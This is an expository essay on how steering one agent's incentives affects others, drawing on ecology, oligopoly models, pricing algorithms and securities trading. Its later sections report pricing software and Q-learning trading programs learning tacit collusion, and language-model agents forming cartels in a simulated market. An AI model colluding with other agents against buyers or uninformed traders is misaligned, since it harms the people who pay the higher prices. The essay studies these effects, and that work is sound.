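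Ballester and colleagues also study what happens when an agent is removed. Removing agent 1 from the chain leaves agents 2 and 3 each choosing 0.714. Agent 2's payoff rises from 0.043 to 0.255, while agent 3's falls from 0.389 to 0.255 because agent 1 no longer holds down agent 2's choice.

An intervention that helps the group can also hurt a member. Galeotti and colleagues work out how a planner with a limited budget should adjust incentives to raise the total payoff. When actions are substitutes and the budget is large, the best plan in this chain is roughly to raise the incentives of agents 1 and 3 and lower agent 2's, so that neighbors don't crowd each other out.

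### When even the sign is unknown

Ecologists use the same kind of matrix to predict how a lasting change to one species affects the others. Bender, Case and Gilpin (1984), in *Perturbation Experiments in Community Ecology*, distinguished a *press*, a sustained change, from a *pulse*, a single disturbance that the community can recover from. Steering an agent is a press because its new disposition lasts. If the numbers in the chain stand for populations instead of actions, the matrix describes three competing species, and its first column gives the effects on all three of a press on species 1.

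An ecologist using the matrix has to know how strongly the species interact, and small errors in those strengths can reverse the prediction. Suppose agents 1 and 3 also compete directly, with strength c. Agent 3 then loses from agent 1's expansion but still gains from agent 2's retreat, and the net change in its action is proportional to 0.16 − c. Its action rises by 0.009 if c is 0.1 and falls by 0.006 if c is 0.2.

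In *The Indeterminacy of Ecological Interactions*, Yodzis (1988) gave the links in known food webs random but plausible strengths and calculated the effects of a press (a sustained change to one species) many times. For many pairs of species, the direction of the effect changed from one set of strengths to another.

Sometimes the pattern of positive and negative links is enough to determine the sign of an effect. Giordano and Altafini (2017), in *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks*, show that this is true in a stable community when every closed loop of links contains an even number of negative ones. The original chain meets this condition because its only loops run from one agent to a neighbor and back, through two negative links. Direct competition between agents 1 and 3 adds loops of three negative links, so the pattern no longer guarantees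 the sign. Food webs rarely meet the condition, because a predator reduces its prey while the prey feeds the predator, which forms a loop with one negative link.

*How to predict community responses to perturbations* (Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues, 2013) tested such predictions against a real invasion, the arrival of the peacock bass, a predatory fish, in Gatun Lake in Panama. The model used simple scaling rules in place of measured interaction strengths, and it got the direction of change right for nine of the lake's twelve groups of species. It wrongly predicted that the black tern, a bird, would benefit as competing predators declined, but the terns declined too. The researchers suspect they overestimated how much the competitors would suffer from losing a shared prey.

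More data may not help if it all comes from undisturbed communities. In *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions*, Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues (2024) used daily counts from 110 laboratory communities of three to five single-celled species. For each community they found 500 versions of a standard model that fitted the counts about equally well, then simulated a press on each species in turn. For 91% of the simulated effects, fewer than 85% of the versions predicted the same direction of change, gain or loss. In the five-species community that the researchers show in detail, the versions gave consistent predictions for the pressed species itself but for almost nothing else. The researchers did not carry out the presses on the real communities, so the study shows how much the models' predictions differed but not which were right.

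An experiment can avoid some of this uncertainty. *Mutual Linearity in Nonlinear Population Dynamics* (Liang, 2026) studies the same standard model, the generalized Lotka-Volterra equations. In this model, any lasting change to one species' own equation moves the equilibrium populations along a single straight line, whatever the kind or size of the change, as long as no species dies out or arrives. Measuring the equilibrium populations before and after one change is enough to find the line. In the chain, agent 3's action rises by 0.4 for every 1 that agent 2's falls, no matter what somebody does to agent 1. An observer could learn this ratio from one trial without knowing any of the interaction strengths.

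The shortcut works only if the change acts on a single species and the other species' growth rates are linear in the populations. Changing a feeding rate, for example, alters both the predator's gains and the prey's losses, so it can move the populations off the line.

### Where linear prediction fails

The inverse matrix is exact for the chain because every best response is linear. In most systems the matrix contains slopes measured at the starting point, and Aufderheide and colleagues caution that its predictions hold only for reasonably small changes. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, for example, a 1% increase in pA from equal rates raises C's share by about 0.22 percentage points. Extending that slope to a quadrupling of pA would give C the entire population, but C's actual share at the balance point would be 2/3.

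Even in the chain, the prediction fails once an agent's action reaches zero. Raising agent 1's incentive from 1 to 1.5 lowers agent 2's action to zero and raises agent 3's to 1. Any further increase has no effect on agent 3, because its only rival is already at zero. If agent 1's incentive rose to 2, the matrix would give 1.118 for agent 3's action and −0.294 for agent 2's, but the true values are 1 and 0. Liang shows that in the ecological model, the populations follow a straight line until a species dies out, then continue along a new line without the part of the effect that had passed through that species.

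Strong competition can also produce several equilibria. *Strategic Interaction and Networks* (Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours, 2011) finds that a number calculated from the network, its lowest eigenvalue, determines whether the equilibrium is sure to be unique. For the three-agent chain, it is unique whenever the strength of competition is below about 0.71. When the eigenvalue condition fails, some agents do nothing in every stable equilibrium.

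Suppose the strength is 1.2 instead of 0.4, with all incentives again equal to 1. In one stable equilibrium, agents 1 and 3 each choose 1 and agent 2 chooses 0. In the other, agent 2 chooses 1 and its neighbors choose 0. If the agents start in the second equilibrium, raising agent 1's incentive by up to 0.2 has no effect. Just above 0.2, agent 1 begins to act, agent 2 cuts back, and agent 1 expands further until agent 2 stops. Agent 3's action then jumps from 0 to 1, and its payoff rises from 0 to 0.5. If the agents had started in the first equilibrium, the same change to agent 1 would not have affected agents 2 or 3.

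## Competing sellers: who gains when one becomes more aggressive or more restrained

In the chain, agent 2 did less when agent 1 did more. Rival sellers may instead become more aggressive when one of them does. Their reaction depends largely on whether they compete by setting quantities or prices.

*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) introduced the terms strategic substitutes and strategic complements for these two reactions. In that paper, a higher quantity or a lower price counts as more aggressive play.

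### Sellers who choose quantities

Suppose three sellers make the same product at no cost. Each decides how many units to make, and every unit sells for 120 minus total output. If the other two make X units between them, a seller who makes q units earns q(120 − X − q). This is highest when q = (120 − X)/2. Each extra unit from a rival therefore lowers a seller's best output by half a unit, which makes the products strategic substitutes.

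In equilibrium, each seller makes 30 units, sells them at a price of 30 and earns 900. Buyers' surplus, the most buyers would have paid for their units minus what they did pay, is 4,050.

Now suppose a developer gives one seller's agent an extra reward of 40 for every unit it sells. This reward affects only the agent's choices, so the profits below exclude it. The agent's best output becomes (160 − X)/2, and in the new equilibrium it makes 60 units while each rival makes 20. The price falls to 20. The changed seller earns 1,200, each rival earns 400, and buyers' surplus rises to 5,000.

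The changed seller gains only because its rivals cut their output. If it made 60 units while each rival stayed at 30, total output would be 120 and the price would be zero. Each rival therefore loses 900 from the direct part of the effect and recovers 400 from the response part.

The rivals can cut their output in response only if they learn of the change or infer it from the market. If the agent expected them to stay at 30 units, it would make 50. The price would then be 10, and the changed seller would earn 500 instead of its original 900. A reward that the rivals never detect therefore hurts all three sellers.

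A penalty of 20 per unit sold has the opposite effect. The changed seller makes 15 units and its rivals make 35 each, at a price of 35. The changed seller's profit falls to 525, each rival's rises to 1,225, and buyers lose 437.5. Had the rivals stayed at 30 units, each would have earned 1,350. Each expands because that is its best response, but their combined expansion lowers the price and reduces each rival's gain by 125.

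### Sellers who choose prices

In a second market, the three products differ a little, so a seller who charges more than its rivals keeps some of its customers. Each seller's sales are 90 − 2(own price) + 0.5(sum of the others' prices) units, again with no production costs. Its best price is [90 + 0.5(sum of the others' prices)] / 4. When a rival cuts its price, a seller's best price falls too, so the prices are strategic complements. In equilibrium all three charge 30, sell 60 units and earn 1,800.

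Suppose a developer holds one seller's price at 37. The rivals raise theirs to 31 and earn 1,922 each, while the restrained seller earns 1,739. Each rival gains 105 from customers who leave the restrained seller and another 17 from the rivals' own price increases. Buyers pay more whichever seller they choose.

If the developer instead holds the aggressive seller's price at 23, the rivals cut theirs to 29. The aggressive seller earns 1,679 and each rival earns 1,682, so its aggression costs it about as much as it costs each rival.

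| Change to one seller | Its profit | Each rival's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity market: reward of 40 per unit | +300 | −500 | +950 |
| Quantity market: penalty of 20 per unit | −375 | +325 | −437.5 |
| Price market: price held at 23 | −121 | −118 | +583.5 |
| Price market: price held at 37 | −61 | +122 | −496.5 |

In both markets, rivals lose and buyers gain when one seller becomes more aggressive, and the reverse happens when it becomes more restrained. The rivals' reactions partly offset the change in the quantity market and reinforce it in the price market.

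Changing a seller's instructions for one market can also affect its rivals in another. Bulow and colleagues studied firms that operate in two markets, where a firm's actions in one affect its costs in the other. If one factory supplies both markets and its unit costs rise with output, an agent rewarded for selling more in the first market will find it more expensive to supply the second. It will compete less hard there, and its rivals will gain.

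### Steering an agent away from profit to earn more profit

In the quantity market, the changed seller's owner earns more from an agent that doesn't maximize profit than from one that does. The most profitable reward for the owner is 40 per unit. A smaller reward would leave too much of the market to the rivals, and a larger one would lower the price too far.

Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers described it in 1985 for owners who hire managers with goals other than profit. In 1987, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed how owners would pay managers on a mix of profit and revenue, encouraging sales when firms compete on quantity and discouraging them when firms compete on price.

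In the price market, the owner's best choice is a penalty of about 2.2 per unit sold, which leads its agent to charge 31.15. This restraint raises the owner's earnings from 1,800 to 1,802 and benefits the rivals much more, with each earning 1,820. Any fixed price above about 32.3, including the 37 in the example, leaves the owner worse off than before.

The results change when every owner chooses the best reward or penalty given what the others have chosen. In the quantity market, all three owners settle on a reward of 24 per unit. Each seller then makes 36 units at a price of 12 and earns 432, less than half the original 900. In the price market, all three settle on a penalty of 2.25, and each seller charges 31.5 and earns 1,843.

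A developer who supplies agents to many sellers could easily be misled by testing the reward of 40 on only one seller, which would show a gain of 300. If the developer then gave all three sellers the same reward, each would make 40 units, the price would be zero and nobody would earn anything.

### Mergers and cartels that help outsiders

When two sellers merge, they stop competing with each other, so a merger works much like steering both of them toward restraint. In the quantity market, the merged pair and the remaining seller each make 40 units, and the price rises from 30 to 40. The remaining seller's profit rises from 900 to 1,600. The merged pair also earns 1,600, which is less than the combined 1,800 the two sellers earned before merging.

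The outsider's response makes the merger unprofitable. If the outsider had stayed at 30 units, the merged pair would have produced 45 units and earned 2,025. Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds showed in 1983 that when firms compete by choosing quantities, with a straight-line demand curve and equal, constant unit costs, a merger lowers its members' combined profit unless it includes at least 80% of the firms.

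In the price market, the merger is profitable. The merged sellers raise their prices to 35.2, and the outsider raises its own to 31.3. Each merged seller's profit rises from 1,800 to 1,860, while the outsider's rises to 1,960. The outsider gains more because it faces a less aggressive rival without giving up sales itself.

A cartel of the same two sellers would charge the same prices as the merged firm. The outsider's customers would pay 1.3 more per unit on about 63 units, or 82 in total, and the cartel's own customers would pay about 551 more. Lawyers call the outsider's price increase *umbrella pricing* because it happens under the cover of the cartel.

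European law lets customers claim compensation from a cartel even if they bought from a firm outside it. Stanley's *The umbrella effect* describes a cartel that rigged bids for elevators and escalators, which the European Commission punished in 2007. On some contracts, a firm outside the cartel underbid it and won. The Austrian state railway, which had bought equipment in several projects, sought damages for those contracts too, arguing that the cartel had raised prices generally.

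Austria's supreme court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Kone AG and Others v ÖBB-Infrastruktur AG* (2014) that national law may not categorically bar such claims. The law firm Eubelius explains in *Cartel participants can be liable for higher prices charged by non-participants* that the buyer must show that the cartel was liable to lead independent sellers to raise their prices, given the circumstances and the characteristics of the market, and that its members were in a position to know this.

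These conditions require evidence about the response part of a third-party effect, because the outsider chose its own price. But the ruling concerns cartels, and a single seller can cause the same kind of loss. When a developer holds one seller's price at 37, each rival's customers pay 1 more per unit on 62 units, and they have no cartel to sue.

### When one seller gets faster software

A seller's price can also rise because a rival's software has improved. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, give an example with two sellers, each selling a quantity equal to 1 − its own price + the other's price. When both set prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1.

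Now suppose seller 2 gets software that lets it change its price halfway through each period, while seller 1 still sets its price only at the start. Seller 2's best price is (1 + seller 1's price)/2. If seller 1 cuts its price, seller 2 will soon cut its own by half as much, so seller 1's cut attracts fewer customers than it used to. Seller 1 therefore raises its price to 1.2, and seller 2 charges 1.1. Seller 1's profit rises to 1.08 and seller 2's to 1.21.

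If seller 2 can react instantly, seller 1 charges 1.5 and earns 1.125, while seller 2 charges 1.25 and earns 1.56. Seller 1, which was not altered, gains from its rival's improvement. It would lose that gain by catching up, because when both can change prices equally often, each charges 1 and earns 1 again.

Brown and MacKay also collected hourly prices of allergy drugs at five large American online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two of the retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily and two changed them weekly. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fastest retailers changed their prices for the same product 13% and 34% more often than they otherwise would have. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest, and the weekly ones about 30% more.

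This pattern fits the model, but other differences between the retailers could also explain it. Brown and MacKay found that shipping and distribution costs were not the main cause, though they note that the slower retailers' customers may be willing to pay more. In a simulation fitted to the data, the differences in technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lowered buyers' surplus by 4%, compared with a market where all sellers set prices simultaneously.

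The effect on buyers can be much larger if the fast seller also commits to a pricing rule for a long time. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) gives an example in which two sellers each charge 1 and earn 0.75 in ordinary competition. One then adopts software that reacts instantly and follows a fixed rule. The software charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15, and switches to its most profitable response if the rival charges anything else. Under this rule, no price earns the rival more than 2.15 does.

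| Software of the changed seller | Its profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Instant reaction | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Instant reaction and a fixed rule | 1.21 | 0.76 |

Adding the fixed rule to instant reaction leaves the rival's profit at 0.76, so a developer who checked only the other seller would see no difference between the two kinds of software. The extra profit comes from buyers, who end up worse off than if the two sellers had colluded and charged 2 each. The rival doesn't need to understand the rule. In simulations where the rival saw only its own prices and profits and adjusted its price by trial and error, a simpler rule still pushed that price above the competitive level.

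### Gas stations with one adopter or two

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened when German gas stations began to use pricing software around 2017. Stations must report price changes in real time, so the researchers had prices for every station from 2016 to 2018. They could not see which stations had bought software, so they looked for abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how fast it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks, which gave 3,323 adopters. Over half of the shifts came in the spring or summer of 2017.

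Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. Adopters were in denser areas and faced more competition, for example. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. Headquarters can make adoption cheaper for all of a brand's stations, and its decision to do so should not depend on conditions at any one station.

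Average margins, the gap between the retail price and the wholesale price plus taxes, rose by 0.9 cents per liter, or about 11%, at stations with a competitor in their postal code. Margins did not change significantly at stations without one, which should also have benefited if the gains came from better forecasts of demand or costs.

The clearest comparison comes from nearly 1,300 postal codes with exactly two stations. In 780 of them neither station adopted, in 390 only one did, and in about 100 both did. When only one station adopted, neither the market's average margin nor the other station's margin changed significantly. When both adopted, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents per liter, or about 38%.

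The effect of one station's adoption on its rival therefore seems to depend on whether the rival already uses such software. A developer who tested the software at one station in each market would have found no harm to drivers. The harm appeared only after the second station adopted it too, and mostly a year or more later. The researchers take the delay as a sign that the software gradually learned not to compete. In these markets, a station became 18 percentage points more likely to match a rival's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to match an increase, so undercutting a rival became less profitable.

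Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarize a later version of the study, which used four signs of adoption and classified about 20% of stations as adopters, down from about 30% in the earlier version. Adopters' margins rose by about 15% on average, instead of 9%, and by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all adopted. In the version published in 2024, Assad and colleagues likewise find that margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted.

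Assad and colleagues point out that their results don't fit Brown and MacKay's model of unequal speed, in which one fast seller is enough to raise both prices. One possible reason is that the German software made stations only a little faster. Among stations whose reaction time shifted, the average fell from 64 minutes to 54. The online drug retailers differed far more in speed, with some changing prices hourly and others weekly.

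Brown and MacKay's work could also explain the German result without the software learning to collude. If both sellers in their two-seller example commit to charging 1 plus a third of the other's price, both end up charging 1.5, the price that maximizes their joint profit. Neither can gain by changing its rule, because the other's software would respond to any price cut by cutting its own price a third as much.

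In Melbourne, a change to one gasoline retailer had a large effect on competition. Major retailers there used a platform called Informed Sources to share their stations' prices almost in real time (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023, *Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication*). After an antitrust settlement, one retailer lost access to this detailed data on its rivals. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) found that competition then softened and margins rose. They argue that a retailer who can't see its rivals' prices in detail can't react to them quickly, so its own price becomes a commitment that the others can rely on.

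The University of Liverpool's summary of the research, *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026), reports that the rival firms' profits rose. A related paper, *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (2024), warns that removing just one participant from a price-sharing platform may not stop the others from coordinating.

Drivers in both countries paid more, but they may have no legal claim. Clark and Ershov note that most competition laws focus on communication between firms, so a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no rule in most jurisdictions. They suggest that regulators test such software in simulated markets before firms use it, and check whether it is designed to respond to a rival's price cut in a way that keeps prices high.

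### Language models as sellers

The quantity-market calculations assumed that each seller cares only about its own profit, but language models may not behave that way. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Google's Gemini Pro play a game with the same structure, in which each agent chose a quantity and earned less per unit as the total rose. The agents could not communicate, unlike the language models that formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market covered later.

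Agents settled at the equilibrium when the prompt told them to maximize their profit in the current round only. They tended to cooperate when it described a game of many rounds and explained that everyone could gain together. Yao and colleagues modeled this by giving each agent a weight on the other agents' payoffs. Among similar agents the weight tended toward 1, so each agent valued the others' profits as much as its own. When an opponent produced more than the cooperative quantity, the weight immediately dropped almost to zero.

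In the market with a price of 120 minus total output, three fully cooperative sellers would each make 20 units and earn 1,200. Suppose a developer steers one of them to maximize its own profit. Its best response is to make 40 units, so it earns 1,600 while the others earn 800 each. If the others then stop cooperating, each of the three makes 30 units and earns 900.

| | Changed seller's profit | Each rival's profit | Buyers' surplus |
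|---|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| One turns selfish | 1,600 | 800 | 3,200 |
| The others stop cooperating | 900 | 900 | 4,050 |

Here the rivals respond to aggression by making more, even though the products are strategic substitutes, which would normally lead them to make less. They had been holding back for the group's sake, and the change to one seller removed their reason. A test that ended after the first round would show a gain of 400 for the changed seller, but the lasting effect is a loss of 300.

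The size of the effect depends on the other sellers' instructions and information. If their prompts tell them to consider only the current round, they already make 30 units each, and steering one seller toward its own profit changes nothing. Yao and colleagues also found that agents put less weight on others' payoffs when they could see only market totals and didn't know how many opponents they had. In such a market, a selfish seller would have less cooperation to destroy.

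## A securities market: what one better-informed trader costs the others

Although sellers can usually see a rival's price, traders in shares or bonds can't see what other traders know, so anyone who agrees to a trade risks dealing with someone better informed. If a developer gives one trading agent better information, that risk grows, and even traders who never deal with the agent can lose money as a result.

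Many traders deal with a *market maker*, a firm that is always ready to buy or sell. It buys at one price, the *bid*, and sells at a higher price, the *ask*. The difference is the *spread*. In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) showed that a spread arises even when the market maker has no costs and competition holds its profit to zero. The market maker loses money to better-informed traders, so it has to recover that money from the other traders through the spread.

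### From one informed trader to two

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth 90 or 110, with equal chance. Ten traders are equally likely to arrive next, and each buys or sells one share. Nine are uninformed and trade for reasons such as investing savings or raising cash, so each is as likely to buy as to sell. The tenth knows the share's value, and buys if it is 110 and sells if it is 90.

If the value is 110, the next trader buys with probability 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/2, or 55%. If it is 90, the probability is 45%. A purchase therefore raises the chance that the share is worth 110 from 50% to 55%, so its expected value is 101. The market maker breaks even by asking 101 and, by the same reasoning, bidding 99. In general, if a fraction m of the traders is informed, the ask is 100 + 10m and the bid is 100 − 10m.

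Now a developer gives one of the uninformed traders the same information. With m = 0.2, the ask rises to 102 and the bid falls to 98.

| Average gain per trade | One informed trader | Two informed traders | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed trader | −1 | +8 | +9 |
| Trader who was already informed | +9 | +8 | −1 |
| Each of the eight uninformed traders | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Market maker | 0 | 0 | 0 |

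Gains and losses balance in both cases. With one informed trader, that trader gains 9 and the other nine lose 1 each. With two, the informed pair gains 16 and the other eight lose 2 each. When the second trader becomes informed, that trader's payoff rises by 9 and the payoff of each of the other nine, including the first informed trader, falls by 1.

None of those nine deals with the changed trader, who trades only with the market maker. The market maker loses nothing because it passes the cost on. If it kept quoting 99 and 101, the changed trader would gain 10 per trade instead of 9, and the market maker would lose 10 for every ten trades. That loss is the direct part of the effect. The market maker breaks even again by moving each quote by 1, which collects an extra 1 from every trader, including the changed one. A test that held the quotes fixed would show a loss to the market maker and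 none to the other traders.

This calculation assumes that the market maker knows how many traders are informed. It also assumes that competition keeps the market maker's profit at zero, which may not be true. *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) found in a simulated market that informed orders did the most harm when few traders were informed. Market makers could earn more when more traders were informed, because prices then followed the share's value more closely.

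The agent with better information could also be a market maker. *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* (2026) describes an earlier model by Calcagno and Lovo in which everyone knows which market maker is informed. The others learn from its quotes and adjust their own. The informed market maker makes a profit, while the others earn zero, as they would if they were all competing with equal information.

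### Later traders may pay less

The doubled cost applies to the next trade. As trading continues, each purchase or sale reveals a little about the share's value, and the spread shrinks. Two informed traders reveal it faster than one. Glosten and Milgrom calculate that raising the proportion of informed traders from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the spread for any given beliefs of the market maker, but the price then takes only about a quarter as many trades to reflect nearly all the information.

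In the example, an uninformed trader who arrives after roughly thirty trades pays less on average when the market has two informed traders instead of one. If trading continues until the price reflects nearly all the information, the average spread over the whole period is about half as large with two as with one. The trader who was already informed then loses the most. Its total gain falls by almost four-fifths because it has to share the profit, which also disappears sooner.

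Whether uninformed traders gain or lose therefore depends on how often new private information appears. If it appears every few trades, they are always in the expensive early stage. If it appears once a quarter, before a company reports its earnings, those who trade late in the period may benefit.

In another of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, uninformed traders stop buying as the ask rises, so the market maker has fewer people from whom to recover its losses. When 30% of traders are informed, there can be no ask at which it breaks even, and buying stops. Nobody gains from the trades that don't happen, so the losses are larger than the informed traders' gains. The market can also stay closed, because informed traders can no longer reveal what they know by trading.

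### An overconfident trader

A developer can also change how aggressively an agent trades on information it already has. In *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, Kyle and Wang (1997) studied two informed traders, one of them overconfident about its information. They found that the overconfident trader can earn more than its rational rival, and more than it would earn if it were rational too.

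Their explanation is that overconfidence commits a trader to trading heavily. The two traders' orders are strategic substitutes, because each order moves the price against both of them. A rational trader can't credibly threaten to trade heavily, since it would lose money if its rival ignored the threat. An overconfident trader will trade heavily anyway, and a rival who knows this trades less. Overconfidence thus works like the extra reward per unit that made a seller's agent expand in the quantity market.

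A simplified version of this market, based on Albert Kyle's 1985 model, shows how large the effects are. Two traders learn a piece of news that changes a share's value by a random amount, typically about $1 up or down. Uninformed traders' orders add up to a random total, typically about 1,000 shares. The market maker sees only the sum of all the orders and sets the price at which it breaks even on average.

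When both informed traders are rational, each orders 707 shares for every $1 of news and earns $236 per round on average. If a developer makes one of them treat every $1 of news as $1.40, and its rival and the market maker both know this, the overconfident trader orders 1,500 shares per $1 of news and the rival cuts its order to 500.

| Average dollars per round | Changed trader | Informed rival | All uninformed traders | Share of the news in the price |
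|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rational | 236 | 236 | −471 | 67% |
| One overconfident | 300 | 100 | −400 | 80% |
| Both overconfident | 125 | 125 | −249 | 93% |

The informed rival loses $136, more than half its profit, while the uninformed traders save $71. In Glosten and Milgrom's market, the uninformed traders paid for the change because the developer created a second trader with private information. In this market both traders already had private information, and the overconfident one pushes more of it into the price, which leaves less for either to profit from. Because the same news now produces a much larger order, the market maker also moves the price less for each share ordered, so uninformed traders buy and sell at better prices.

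Overconfidence raises a trader's profit only if the others know about it. If the rival and the market maker still expected a rational trader, the overconfident one would order 1,131 shares per $1 of news and earn $151 instead of $236. Even when they do know, a trader in this market who overestimates the news by more than about 79% earns less than a rational one would.

The last row of the table shows that when both owners choose an overconfident trader, each gets $125 instead of $236. Yet each owner does better with an overconfident trader whatever the other does. Kyle and Wang find this prisoner's dilemma, in which both funds hire overconfident managers, for some settings of their model.

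A trader's overconfidence can also help its informed rival. *On the Impacts of Overconfidence under Information Diversity* studies traders who know about different things, such as a company's sales and its legal troubles. If the two traders in the example each had a separate piece of news, the same 40% overestimate would raise the rival's profit from $354 to $369. The two would no longer compete to use the same information, and the rival would benefit because the market maker would move the price less per share. The overconfident trader's profit would fall from $354 to $310, because its rival would have no reason to trade less.

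The economist Terrance Odean likewise found that overconfidence raised trading volume but left overconfident traders worse off. Many of the traders in his models are too small to affect the price, so their confidence can't crowd out other traders. His finding fits an older view, which *Overconfidence and Market Performance* traces back at least to the economist Alchian in 1950, that irrational traders earn less and either learn to act more rationally or lose their place to traders who already do.

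### Races measured in millionths of a second

Speed gives a trader an advantage much like private information. When public news changes a share's value, the market maker's old quotes are briefly wrong, which leaves it in the same position as if it had met an informed trader. The market maker tries to cancel the quotes while faster traders try to trade against them, and the exchange processes whichever message arrives first.

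Ordinary market data record only the winners of these races. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data held 2.2 billion messages about FTSE 350 stocks from 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

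Aquilina and colleagues found about one race per minute for each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of all wins and losses. A tick is the smallest step by which a price can change, and an average race was worth only about half a tick. Together, though, the races made up about a third of the effective spread, a measure of what traders pay to trade immediately.

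Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act like a tax of about 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. They also estimate that a market design without such races would lower trading costs by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide.

These figures cover all races, so they don't show the effect of making one firm faster. If a firm speeds up and wins a race that another fast trader would have won, its gain comes from that trader, and the market maker loses the same amount as before. If it beats a market maker that would otherwise have canceled its quote in time, the market maker takes a new loss, which other traders pay for through the spread. Because six firms win and lose most races, much of one firm's gain from extra speed may come from its closest rivals. A developer would need to know whom the faster agent beats to tell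 who bears the loss.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Informed traders can also trade less aggressively, which helps their rivals at everyone else's expense. In the market with the $1 of news, if the two informed traders coordinated to maximize their joint profit, each would order 500 shares per $1 of news instead of 707 and earn $250 instead of $236. The uninformed traders' losses would rise from $471 to $500, and the price would reflect only half the news.

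Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether simple learning programs would develop such restraint on their own. They simulated a similar market with two informed traders run by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how well each action pays in each situation. The programs mostly chose the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tried a random one. The two programs couldn't communicate, and each used only its own profits, past prices and the share's values. They learned to trade less aggressively than competitors would and earned more than the competitive profit. The more they held back, the less accurate prices became and the more it cost others to trade.

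The programs reached this result in two ways. In one, uninformed orders were small and many other investors traded on long-term value alone, so prices clearly reflected how heavily the informed traders had traded. The programs held back if the last price move was moderate and traded heavily if it was sharp, which punishes a trader who stops holding back.

When prices were noisier, the restraint came from a flaw in learning. A heavy order loses a lot of money if uninformed traders happen to trade in the same direction. After such a loss, the program lowers its estimate of what heavy orders earn, so it rarely places them again and the estimate stays too low. A lucky gain has no lasting effect, because the program keeps repeating the action until later results correct the estimate. Both programs therefore stop placing heavy orders, and both earn more as a result.

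Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion when there is no agreement or intent. The label matters legally, but the uninformed traders lose money either way. The cause matters more than the label to a developer, because it determines what happens when one of the traders changes.

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively for one period, and compared the two versions using the same random draws. Q-learning traders had moved 86% of the way from competition to a cartel, yet when one traded more aggressively, the other didn't respond at all and the change was profitable. When uninformed orders were much smaller, the other trader did respond, but too weakly to make the change unprofitable.

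Steering one of these traders toward its own best response would therefore hurt the other without provoking retaliation. In the example market, with the market maker's pricing rule held at its competitive setting, two traders in a cartel would earn $265 each. If one switched to its best response, it would earn $298 and the other would earn $199.

### Language models as traders

Tran and Yu also put language models in this market. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly as a rational competitor would. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, failed to adjust to the amount of uninformed trading. It traded far too heavily when there was little uninformed trading, and so lightly when there was a lot that it looked like a member of a cartel. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Qwen3-8B would therefore hurt an informed rival when uninformed trading is low and help it when uninformed trading is high, although neither model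 was trading in order to hurt or help a rival.

More capable models seem to take profit from weaker ones. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran 4,076 prediction markets in which three language models traded shares that paid £1 or nothing. Each model held part of the information needed to work out the answer. In the main experiment, a model's profit rose with its own score on an index of general capability and fell as its group's average score rose.

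An automatic market maker set the prices, so the traders could profit at its expense as well as one another's. Their combined profit depended only on the starting price, the final price and the correct answer. If a stronger trader leaves the final price unchanged, it gains only what the others lose. If it moves the final price closer to the correct answer, the combined profit rises at the market maker's expense, and the others may lose less or gain.

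Galanis's results don't separate these cases cleanly. Eight of the twelve teams in the main experiment were three copies of one model, and in the four mixed teams each model always traded in the same position. Position matters because in theory the last trader earns the most. A direct test would replace one model, keep the other two and repeat the market with the replacement in each position.

Comparisons with a theoretical price can also mislead. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested language models in a classic trading experiment where human traders reliably reach the competitive price, and the models didn't behave the same way. A price above the competitive level is therefore weak evidence that models are colluding, unless the experimenter also knows what price they reach without colluding. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that few studies have observed such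 agents trading together in a live market. Customers have already begun to use them in one. Galanis notes that the American brokerage Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts.

### Who benefits from more accurate prices

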